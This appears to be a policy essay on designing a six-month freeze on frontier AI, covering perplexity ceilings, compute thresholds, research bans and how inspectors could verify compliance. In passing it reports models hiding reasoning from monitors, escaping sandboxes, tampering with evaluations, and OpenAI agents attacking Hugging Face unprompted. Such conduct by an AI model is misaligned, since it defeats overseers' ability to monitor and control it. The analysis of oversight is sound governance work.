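A freeze on the whole frontier requires a measure that can rank models from rival companies, but OpenAI's scores rank only its own. Loss per token is unsuitable because companies split text into tokens differently. Lambert warns in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* that changing the size of a model's vocabulary is enough to lower its perplexity.

Take a text of 1,000 bytes, which is about 1,000 characters of ordinary English. One company's tokenizer cuts it into 250 tokens and its model has a loss of 0.80. Another's cuts it into 200 tokens and its model has a loss of 1.00. The first model seems far better, but both have a total loss of 200 over the whole text. Dividing by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, converts this into 289 bits, so both models can compress the text to 0.29 bits per byte. In general,

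bits per byte = (L × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2).

A text has the same number of bytes whichever tokenizer is used. A rule based on loss per token would be unfair and would invite evasion. By switching from the first tokenizer to the second, a developer could raise a model's loss per token from 0.76 to 0.95 without making the model any worse. That would place it between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on OpenAI's scale.

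Manheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so they would appear closer to any fixed limit on loss per token. Boaz Barak of OpenAI and others answered that they were not making a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was not hard. Manheim objects that Anthropic should not have to argue for a fair adjustment to a rule that its competitor drafted.

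Microsoft has provided the only direct comparison between companies so far. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, reported that MAI-2 Base had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, roughly level with GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokenizer, and OpenAI gave Microsoft permission to use the data. Suleyman called this access a special case and suggested that others might need to use bits per byte and different test sets.

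Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December, running from Claude 1 to three unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). But Anthropic used its own data and units, and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that people can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights. Separate curves would be enough for a developer ceiling, which compares each company only with itself, but a world ceiling requires testing every company's models on the same text.

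### A neutral, secret test text

Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could make a shared dataset fairly easily. Collecting the text does seem easy, but keeping the test fair for six months would take more care.

The test text should be unpublished, and no developer should have trained on it. The safest method is to commission new writing for each round and run the registered baseline models on it alongside the new ones, as with secret questions.

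The text should also cover much more than code, including science, law, everyday conversation and several languages, with a separate score for each. The proportions act as weights in the overall score, so a test made up mostly of code would do little to hold back a company that was improving its model at biology. The organisers would have to fix the proportions before the start date and publish them, while keeping the text itself secret.

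Testers should give every model the same amount of preceding text before each prediction, because more context usually makes the next token easier to guess. They also need the base model, since later training changes the model's probabilities and can worsen the score even as the model becomes more useful. Pachocki admits that newer methods can blur the line between training phases. For example, a company might mix reasoning exercises into pretraining, or return to pretraining after some reinforcement learning. The rules would have to specify which saved version counts and require the company to keep it.

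Finally, the tester must not give the text to the developer, and the developer will not want to give its weights to the tester. Microsoft's arrangement with OpenAI shows that two companies can share a test if they trust each other enough. Rivals in a freeze probably would not have that trust, so an independent body would have to run the models somewhere neither side could copy the text or the weights.

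Kaplan would not rely on a single loss limit even if the test were perfect. According to IT之家, he instead wants benchmarks of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI is speeding up research, outside auditors stationed on site, and a delay before developers use a new model to build its successor. For a freeze, a perplexity limit looks most useful as an early check on large new base models, alongside a ceiling on what finished systems can do.

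### Limits relative to people

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman extended Pachocki's idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on how smart superintelligence can become relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman think the first test should be whether people can still monitor the models.

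The essay calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and proposes using it alongside other evaluations. The comparison with IQ is misleading in one respect, because perplexity has no human reference point. Language models probably overtook people at guessing the next token years ago, but they remain much worse than people at many kinds of work. A limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence would therefore need a second scale, which the essay does not supply.

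Monitoring is no easier to turn into a pass mark. According to IT之家, Kaplan conceded that a stronger base model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. He also found that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what appears in its chain of thought when asked. He still expects that strengthening the separate monitoring models as the main models grow would help catch specific misconduct, such as escaping a sandbox (a sealed test environment) or tampering with an evaluation. Stein-Perlman is more pessimistic and doubts that anyone will soon find a way to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. A cap that stayed until such evidence existed could last indefinitely, whereas a six-month freeze would expire whether or not monitoring had improved.

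NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman described the proposal on X as "a high-level idea" and wrote that the details would matter a lot. He and Brockman do not specify a number for the first threshold, a body to judge whether safeguards are sufficient or a penalty for crossing it early. Business Standard notes that governments would have to decide how to enforce such rules and whether to apply them across borders. Altman has suggested that the companies could discuss perplexity as part of the safety standards they agreed to develop under the White House accord.

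Altman and Brockman explain why a promise might not be enough. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September without knowing whether other companies were following comparable standards, which they say put it at a real competitive disadvantage. They want shared standards so that more cautious companies do not lose out. But a company that stopped at a perplexity limit would lose out to any rival that ignored it, unless someone could detect the breach and make the rival stop.

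## Limits on compute, training and research

A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so outsiders have a chance of noticing it before the model exists, but nobody can notice an ability that early. This is the main reason most people who draft rules for halting AI restrict computation, chips and research, even when they are worried about ability.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a treaty that would hold AI well short of superintelligence, possibly for decades. They would prefer to limit training according to what the finished system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that beforehand, so they limit the computation used in training as a proxy. They point out that arms control treaties have often limited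 quantities. A 1922 treaty limited the displacement of warships, and a 1974 treaty limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

### How a compute threshold works

A developer can estimate the size of a training run before starting it. For most language models,

pretraining FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with 32 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes about 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Inspectors can check that figure by multiplying the number of chips by their working speed and the length of the run. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, working at half their top speed, would take 7.3 days to do 10^22 FLOP and two years to do 10^24. At the same speed, doing 10^24 FLOP in a month would take about 390 chips.

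The draft treaty has four main limits.

| What it covers | Limit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Any training run | 10^22 FLOP | Above this, the developer must report the run beforehand and get approval |
| Further training of an existing model | 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited above this |
| Any training run | 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited above this |
| A group of connected AI chips | Computing power of 16 H100s | Above this, the chips must be in a declared and monitored facility |

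These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses, and they chose a low ceiling partly because they expect algorithms to improve before any treaty takes effect. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could change a threshold for up to 30 days without waiting for the member governments. The same body could let some projects exceed the limits, such as medical AI, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations.

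Chips can do more operations per second with less precise numbers, so a developer might try to make a training run look smaller by changing the number format. The draft treaty would count either the actual operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

Chip factories could continue production, and monitors would track each new AI chip until it reached a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit on chip clusters would affect very few individuals. It would also make secret training slow, because a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would need two years to reach the prohibited level.

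The timetable is the part least suited to a six-month freeze, because governments would have 120 days to find and register their chips, and two thirds of the freeze would be over by then. Scher and colleagues mention a staged alternative that would fit better, in which data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would register in the first 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. Even so, governments should count most of the chips before the freeze starts.

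### Better algorithms under a fixed limit

As Finke pointed out, better algorithms and data can still improve models under a limit on training computation. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training computation by the gain from better algorithms. If algorithms improve g-fold a year and the limit stays at C, then after t years

effective compute = C × g^t.

Six months is half a year, so the gain during a freeze is the square root of g.

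| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Effective compute after six months at the same limit |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.7 times |
| 6-fold | 2.4 times |
| 16-fold | 4 times |
| 60-fold | 7.7 times |

The 3-fold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which the draft treaty cites. Using models from 2012 to 2023, they estimated how much less computation later models needed to predict text as well as earlier ones. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used benchmark scores instead and found somewhat faster progress. The 6-fold row is a rough allowance for that faster rate.

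The highest range comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a quick analysis on the forum LessWrong by Aaron Scher, the draft treaty's first author. He compared models from 2023 to 2025 and estimated that the training computation needed to match a given benchmark score fell 16- to 60-fold a year. He warned that his analysis might contain major mistakes.

These estimates differ mostly because they measure different things. Ho's covers only pretraining, while Scher's also includes gains from reasoning and other post-training. Scher also measured how little compute a developer would need to reach a level that somebody else had already reached. Catching up is easier than leading, since followers can copy published methods and train on a stronger model's answers. His range therefore probably overstates how fast the world's best system would improve under a fixed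 limit. It is more relevant to a developer ceiling, which would also hold back the followers.

A freeze could reduce all these rates. Researchers find better algorithms largely by testing them in training runs, and some methods show a clear benefit only in large runs. Followers would also have no new frontier models to copy. But laboratories would start the freeze with many ideas they had already tested on a small scale, and they may not run out of these in six months.

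Algorithmic progress is also uneven. According to Scher and colleagues, Ho's study attributes a 7.2-fold saving in compute to the transformer alone, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. That equals about two years of average progress. Drafters therefore cannot use a typical rate to predict how much algorithms will improve in any particular six months.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. If computation grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold a year, effective compute normally grows about 3.7-fold in six months. Holding computation constant would reduce that to 1.7-fold. Measured in doublings, about two fifths of the normal growth would remain, or just over half if algorithms improved 6-fold a year.

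A freeze could largely stop this leak by setting the limit far below the size of existing frontier runs, as the draft treaty does. Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 20 times the treaty's ceiling. If today's best models used at least that much, a new model trained at the ceiling in month six would have less than half their effective compute, even if algorithms improved at Scher's 60-fold rate. Developers would get much better results by starting from a model they already had.

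### Gains without new pretraining

Companies publish little about how much each stage of training adds to their best models, but researchers have measured the gains on models whose weights are public. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to the base model of DeepSeek-V3. The company tested the resulting model on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students. It then had the model answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer.

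DeepSeek also used distillation, training smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced largely with its new reasoning model. Distillation improved one of the smaller models, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, much more than applying reinforcement learning directly did.

In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues spent far less, fine-tuning another Qwen model of the same size on only 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from one of Google's models. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues left the model unchanged and had an AI agent repeatedly rewrite its own harness, keeping versions that did well on programming tasks.

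| Change | Test | Comparison score | Score with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a base model | AIME 2024 | 15.6% | 71.0% |
| Taking the most common of 64 answers | AIME 2024 | 71.0% | 86.7% |
| Distillation instead of direct reinforcement learning | AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples | AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 50.0% |
| Agent rewrites its own harness | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |

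A ban on pretraining alone would leave all five open.

The table probably overstates what developers could do with a 2026 frontier model. The AIME has only 30 questions and covers one narrow skill. Most of these experiments also started with a model that had never been trained to reason at length. Today's best models have already had a great deal of reinforcement learning, so more of it should help them less.

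Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models is better evidence about general ability. The score rose 6.5 points from o1 to o3, close to the roughly 7 points that the best score on Epoch AI's index normally gains in six months. The match is rough because Kaplan used Anthropic's version of the index, but it suggests that post-training and longer reasoning can produce about half a year's progress without a better base model. A six-month ban on pretraining might therefore barely affect what users could do with AI by the end of it.

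The draft treaty's limit on further training would cover some of this. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's reasoning model took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train in total, against 3 × 10^24 for the model it started from. Both figures are rounded, but the extra training may well have exceeded the limit of 10^23 FLOP.

The fine-tuning run in *s1* would fall below the limit. It took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, the largest cluster size the treaty would leave unmonitored. Even at full speed, those chips could have done only about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, one four-hundredth of the reporting threshold. The treaty's limits also apply to each run separately, so a company could divide a large job into smaller ones. A freeze should apply its limits to the total training a model receives after the start date.

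Limits on computation therefore work well for pretraining but poorly for fine-tuning, where drafters have to consider what the training is for. In reinforcement learning, the developer has to write the reward in software before training starts. Rewarding correct proofs or working programs is an attempt to increase ability, while rewarding refusals to help with a bioweapon is an attempt to change behaviour. Some rewards do both, but an inspector who can read the code and the data has much more evidence of the training's purpose than a company's description of its aims would provide.

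Harnesses and inference compute are harder to restrict by purpose, because companies adjust both constantly in ordinary business. The draft treaty is unclear about them. Its definition of frontier methods excludes methods that do not change a model's parameters, such as prompting, but the commentary on its research ban includes better inference algorithms. A six-month freeze should explicitly allow developers to repair a harness but not to redesign it to make the system more capable.

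### Banning research

Even a very good list of forbidden training runs would leave researchers free to find ways round it. The draft treaty therefore restricts research as well, in four areas:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its ability or reduce the computation it needs
- methods for training AI across scattered chips, outside monitored facilities, or for evading the thresholds
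- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

A technical body would sort work in these areas into banned research and controlled research, which could continue under supervision. Governments would have to stop people in their countries from doing banned research and from funding, teaching or publishing it. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it did not advance general ability.

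Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but give three reasons to do it in this case. If the computation needed for a dangerous model falls threefold each year, inspectors have to look for ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually for home computers. A breakthrough could make the thresholds useless with little warning. Somebody might also find a different kind of AI that needs far fewer chips.

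The first of these reasons is much weaker for six months than for decades, since a 1.7-fold saving would not make frontier training possible on a home computer. A new kind of AI is also unlikely to appear and mature in that time. Chip research matters even less, because a new design takes years to reach a data centre. A six-month freeze could reasonably leave out the last two items on the list. The case for restricting new training methods is stronger, because developers could apply them to existing models within weeks.

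The AI Futures Project, whose researchers also examined the perplexity proposal, proposed a slowdown instead in "Plan A" in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look*, the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 through a verified slowdown agreed by the United States and China. Several companies in several countries would continue to develop AI, but gradually. Thomas Larsen, one of the six authors, wants the change to take perhaps a decade rather than the year it might otherwise take.

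This is pacing, so it would allow gains that a freeze forbids. It also differs sharply from the draft treaty on publication. Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author, told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their work, while the treaty would ban publishing some of the same material. Openness makes cheating easier to spot, but it also helps trailing companies catch up. That would be acceptable under a world ceiling. Under a developer ceiling, publishing a leader's methods would tempt every other company to break the rule.

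### Keeping AI out of AI research

Some proposals restrict who does the research, or when. Anthropic's 14-day wait and the longer one that Amodei wants written into law both concern AI systems that work on their own successors, and give human researchers some time to study a new model before it influences the next one. Anthropic argued in June that if AI becomes able to build its successors without help, people's methods for securing, monitoring and shaping it will matter much more.

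Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes two waiting periods, Anthropic's own and one that Amodei proposes to require by law. Anthropic's begins when training ends and covers any model that advances the frontier. During this period, Anthropic cannot use the model for capability research, but it can use the model for security and safety work once it has confirmed that internal use is safe. The legal wait would last 60 to 90 days and cover frontier models with a large increase in ability, and the responsible agency could extend it.

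Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every 120 days. With no wait, it can use its newest model for capability research for all 120 days. With Anthropic's wait, it can use the model for 106 days, so it loses little research time. With a 90-day wait, it can use the model for only 30 days. The company would still use older models during the wait, so the total slowdown depends on how much better the newest one is at research.

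Making new models wait before they do capability research would do little in a freeze, because there should be no new frontier models. A model that finished training the day before the freeze could start this research after two weeks under Anthropic's rule, and even a 90-day wait would leave it half the freeze. The simplest solution is to ban the same research whether people or AI systems do it, and to make each developer answerable for its agents. A lack of instructions should not be a defence, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to.

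Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, prefer incentives to a ban. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which they wrote with colleagues, proposes that governments first specify when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If AI passed that threshold, governments would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to making further automation safer or getting existing AI into wider use.

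Anthropic has already done something similar voluntarily. Mynavi News reports that it recently moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, into safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others.

Incentives alone could not enforce a freeze, since a company could decide that the research was worth more than the reward. But shifting resources would give capability researchers and their chips useful work for the six months, which bans alone do not do. Fewer of them would then return to banned research.

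Fist and colleagues are unsure whether slowing AI down is worthwhile, and they set five tests for any intervention. A freeze does well on one, because people could keep adopting existing AI. It does badly on another, under which rules should target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, because a general freeze would also stop a company from making its model better at translating poetry. Under a third test, a policy should have only small downsides, or be useful anyway, if automated research turns out to be harmless. Losing six months of progress would not be a small downside, though the registers and tests would still be useful.

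### Academic freedom

The draft treaty's research ban would affect many people outside the companies that build frontier models. Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, while roughly 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. Most of those people could never afford a frontier training run, but a ban on publishing or teaching better training methods would still restrict them. Many would probably also avoid permitted topics for fear of misjudging what the ban covers.

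The law is also unsettled. Since 1946, the United States has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether this rule violated free speech. The government also classed cryptography as a defence article until 1996. Scher and colleagues cite the nuclear and cryptography rules as precedents. Both show that governments can restrict research, but the cryptography rules are a weak argument for doing so, because they held back private companies' development and use of cryptography.

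Scher and colleagues reply that the ban would be as narrow as they can make it and that other dangerous fields are already restricted. They cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to guidelines that ruled out certain experiments with recombinant DNA, such as cloning genes for toxins. This precedent is more attractive but also narrower, because the biologists accepted the limits voluntarily and the limits applied only to experiments.

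A six-month freeze can follow Asilomar fairly closely. It could bar experiments that use large amounts of computation or modify frontier models, and leave theory, teaching and publication alone. This would allow some leakage. For example, a researcher might publish a fine-tuning method in month two, and others might use it in month three. But a developer who applied the method to a frontier model would have to give notice, and the ceiling on ability would still apply to the result. Such leakage would be harder to accept in a treaty meant to last for decades.

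### Safety research that raises ability

Safety and capability research often use the same methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback was developed partly to make AI systems do what people want, and it later helped turn language models into popular products. Research on how models work inside could also show developers how to build better ones. A research ban would therefore hinder safety work, as a strict ceiling would, and a broad exemption for safety research would be just as easy to abuse.

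Anthropic's 14-day wait shows that a company can try to separate safety research from capability research by purpose. This is easier inside one company that wants the rule to work than among rivals that want to escape it. Drafters can reduce the problem by basing the rules on what researchers will change. Work that leaves a frontier model's weights unchanged can go ahead freely, whatever people call it, but work that changes them needs notice and a test. Many safety ideas can also be tried first on small models, where an accidental gain in ability would not matter.

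The freeze could still delay some safety research. Some promising methods might work only in a new frontier model built differently from the start, and nobody could try them until the freeze ended. Amodei believes that safety depends partly on how carefully developers train a model. If he is right, the freeze would help researchers more with learning what is wrong with today's models than with learning how to build better ones.

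### A schedule of acts for six months

The schedule below adapts the draft treaty's thresholds to a six-month freeze. "Notice" means the developer must file the code, data and an estimate of the computation before starting, and may not release the result until testers have compared it with the registered version. The ceiling on ability applies to every row.

| Act | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Running and selling registered systems | Allowed | The freeze restricts development and leaves use alone |
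| Fixing security holes and broken software | Allowed | Waiting would leave users exposed to known attacks |
| Interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings | Allowed | Researchers can examine the weights without changing them |
| Testing existing models for dangerous behaviour | Allowed | Testing may reveal ability, but it does not create any |
| Training new models with less than 10^22 FLOP | Allowed | Runs this small are far from the frontier, and students need them |
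| Training new models with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Notice | Better algorithms could make these more capable than their size suggests |
| Safety fine-tuning of a frontier model | Notice | It can raise test scores, and even a tiny run can bring a large gain |
| Updating a model's facts | Notice | New drug warnings are useful, but the same update could add dangerous expertise |
| Distilling a registered model into a cheaper one | Notice | Customers save money, but the method can also help a follower catch up |
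| Pretraining with more than 10^24 FLOP | Barred | It is the likeliest source of a broad rise in ability that nobody can predict |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards better performance on general tasks | Barred | It can produce about half a year's progress from an old base model |
| Redesigning a harness or adding thinking time to increase ability | Barred | Users can gain as much from this as from more training |
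| Large experiments on better training methods, by people or AI | Barred | They would raise effective compute under the same limit |

The notice process for small changes should be quick, or companies will put off safety work to avoid the paperwork. A week is probably enough for an inspector to read the reward code and sample the data. Companies could make emergency security fixes to the model itself immediately and give notice afterwards.

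The hardest case is mixed training, in which developers combine safety examples with mathematics and programming. They often do this so that the model keeps its other skills while it learns to behave better. Banning the mixture would make safety training worse, but allowing it would give companies an easy way to continue ordinary training. One workable rule is to let a developer include mathematics and programming examples that it had used before the freeze began, in the smallest share that keeps the model's old scores steady. New mathematics or programming tasks would count as capability training, even if they made up a small part of the run.

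## Verifying that developers comply

A schedule of permitted and barred acts relies on developers to report what they are doing. Inspectors checking these reports would have to determine whether every developer has declared all the computers that matter, what the declared computers are doing, and whether any system has become more capable.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the problem in a similar way. Their working paper for the research institute RAND draws on 18 expert interviews and covers AI work that uses thousands of chips for months. They point out that a set of checks is only as good as its weakest one, because a cheat will choose the breach that inspectors are least likely to notice. Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of finding a secret data centre, an 80% chance of spotting a false report from a known one, and a 30% chance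 of noticing that a model has improved. A developer that wants to cheat will then improve an existing model, and buying more satellite images will not prevent that.

### Finding the computers

Inspectors would start with a list of AI chips. Under the draft treaty of November 2025, governments would record the location, type and number of chips in every cluster above the size limit, along with serial numbers where possible. They would update the list every 90 days. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction.

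Supply-chain records help inspectors find chips that are missing from the list. According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, using machines that only ASML produces. Two or three companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could therefore follow most new chips from the factory, although China is building its own supply chain. Chips that buyers already own are harder to trace. Manufacturers and distributors have sales records, but there is no international register. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100 chips in 2024. If the list missed even 1% of those, 15,000 to 20,000 chips would be unaccounted for, enough for a very large training run.

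Satellite images and power data can reveal undeclared sites, and governments already have both. A data centre with more than 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because it is large and uses a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect that finding one with fewer than 100 would be quite difficult. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement, because a determined state could build underground or underwater, or spread the work over many small sites. It would then need more builders and suppliers, any of whom might reveal the project.

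Inspectors on site can count chips, compare serial numbers with the list, and install cameras and tamper-evident seals. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. AI has no comparable inspectorate. Visits also reveal little about what the chips are calculating, since a rack training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions.

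The draft treaty allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country to check suspected secret sites. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials could search anyone who left in the meantime. But the treaty's Executive Council must agree unanimously to each inspection, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. Under a freeze, a country suspected of hiding a site should have no vote on inspecting it.

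### How long a hidden run would take

A chip like the H100 can do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, which is 40% of its top speed. The length of a training run is

days = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400).

A run of 10^26 FLOP, about five times the size of GPT-4's, takes about 290 days on 10,000 chips and 58 days on 50,000.

| Size of run | Time on 10,000 chips | Time on 50,000 chips | Chips needed to finish within six months |
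|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 290 days | 58 days | 16,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 29 days | 6 days | 1,600 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 3 days | 14 hours | 160 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 7 hours | 1.4 hours | 16 |

By these figures, intelligence agencies could probably find the sites of the largest runs. A developer that began a run of 10^26 FLOP on the first day of the freeze would need about 16,000 chips to finish in time. A run half the size of GPT-4's would need 1,600 chips, and Scher and his co-authors are unsure whether agencies could find a site that small. At the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, 160 chips would be enough. Newer chips are faster, so a developer using them would need fewer.

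The inspectors' timetable matters too, because a developer with 50,000 hidden chips could complete two runs of 10^26 FLOP in the 120 days that the draft treaty allows for compiling the register. With 10,000 hidden chips, a run that size would be only 63% complete when the freeze ended, but the developer could finish it legally about three and a half months later, well ahead of rivals that had waited. Inspectors therefore have to look for training in progress as well as finished models.

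### What the declared chips are doing

The operator of a declared data centre would keep a record of each job, including the program, the data and the results. For a training run, it would also save the model at regular intervals. Inspectors could choose random stretches of the run, repeat them on chips they trust, and compare the outcome with the next saved version. If the records for 1% of the stretches are false, repeating 50 stretches gives inspectors about a 40% chance of finding at least one false record. Repeating 300 raises the chance to 95%. In a run of 10,000 stretches, repeating 300 would take 3% of the original computation.

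Re-running a job will reproduce the original results only approximately, because different chips round numbers differently. A developer might also produce convincing records of work it never did, and Baker and colleagues list better tests for such fakes as an unsolved problem. More fundamentally, re-running a job checks only work that the developer has reported.

To find unreported work, inspectors need their own estimate of how much computation the chips have done. Sensors could measure power use, and inspectors could compare it with the power that the reported jobs should need. Such estimates are imprecise, which is a serious problem when a freeze lets companies keep huge data centres running. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and inspectors can account for all but 5% of their work. That 5% could amount to 3 × 10^25 FLOP in six months, more than GPT-4's training took. To keep unexplained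 work below 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to account for all but 0.16% of the chips' work.

Network taps, which copy a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers, could help inspectors check whether the traffic fits the jobs that developers declared. The most thorough taps would require manufacturers to redesign networking hardware, some of which they package with the chips.

The most precise records would come from the chips themselves. With a feature called secure boot, a chip runs only approved system software, which could log every job and sign the log with a secret key. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced security features of this kind. But hardware protections have a mixed record at best. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high security certification. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million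 insecure chips would cost about $120 billion.

In 2025, none of these devices was ready for use in policing rival states. Baker and colleagues expected that developers could get round both chip features and external devices until researchers made substantial progress. They knew of only about $4 million in grants for one leading design in 2024, and another $2 million to $10 million announced for related work in 2025. Scher and colleagues, drawing on a 2024 report by Onni Aarne and others, thought ideal on-chip safeguards were two to five years away. Less secure versions might take months, and owners might be able to retrofit existing chips in one or two years if somebody was already tracking the chips.

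A freeze that began soon would therefore need inspectors at the data centres. If they could not tell what some chips were doing, the draft treaty would require the owner to switch those chips off. A shutdown is much easier to verify, but it would take AI services away from people who are supposed to keep them during the freeze.

### Small training runs and ordinary use

Large-scale pretraining differs noticeably from ordinary use because thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly. Scher and colleagues suggest linking chips with slow cables, which would allow inference but prevent large-scale training with the methods of 2025.

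Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because much of it consists of the model attempting tasks. An inspector who could see only power use and network traffic would see much the same pattern as when chips generate text for customers, with occasional updates to the model. Slow cables would probably hinder reinforcement learning less than they hinder pretraining. Fine-tuning can take minutes, as it did in *s1*, and even a run at the draft treaty's limit for further training takes only seven hours on 10,000 chips. An inspector who visited weekly could easily miss either. A company that improves its harness may do no training.

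Baker and colleagues do not claim that their methods cover work this small. They say that small-scale use of frontier models could hide within the error of power sensors, and would need so few people that interviews and whistleblowers are unlikely to be reliable. The same presumably applies to small training runs. Chip logs and network taps might catch small jobs, but they are the methods least ready for use. For now, inspectors would have to detect most small improvements by examining the models.

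### Checking that a system has not changed

The cheapest check is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing a single number in a model's weights gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. Developers would publish the fingerprint of every registered model on the start date. If a model's fingerprint is the same in month five, its weights have not changed, and testers do not need to ask it thousands of questions to confirm this. The method is free, and software companies use it every day.

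But a fingerprint covers only the file, so developers should also fingerprint the harness and its settings. Otherwise, a company could improve those without breaking the match. Harmless changes also break the match, such as storing the weights in a less precise number format to save money. Inspectors would then know the model had changed but not whether it had become more capable, so testers would have to compare it with the sealed copy.

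A matching file also does not prove that the company is using it. Inspectors could take a random sample of the answers that customers receive and have the registered model answer the same questions on a trusted machine. The company would have to record the model's random choices so that inspectors could reproduce its answers. This check would reveal an unregistered model on the market, but not one that only the company's own researchers use. Inspectors need people inside the company to find a model that is used only internally.

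### Embedded evaluators

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. By December 2026 both had let some evaluators in, on different terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes Anthropic's terms, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes OpenAI's. OpenAI had already run a short pilot in the summer, which CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* covers.

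| Arrangement | People and period | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI with METR and Redwood Research (pilot) | One researcher from each, 21 July to 11 August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary, which OpenAI could redact |
| Anthropic with METR | Six researchers, announced in October | Company laptops, office space and tools close to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | METR's own assessments, without Anthropic's approval |
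| OpenAI with Apollo Research | Six people for four months, agreed on 16 November | Selected models, saved versions, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports, which OpenAI can ask to redact |

Anthropic can ask METR to remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR can tell the public about the removals and say whether it thinks they were justified. In OpenAI's pilot, the evaluators could not disclose what the company had redacted. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, but it can publish findings from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo establishes them independently.

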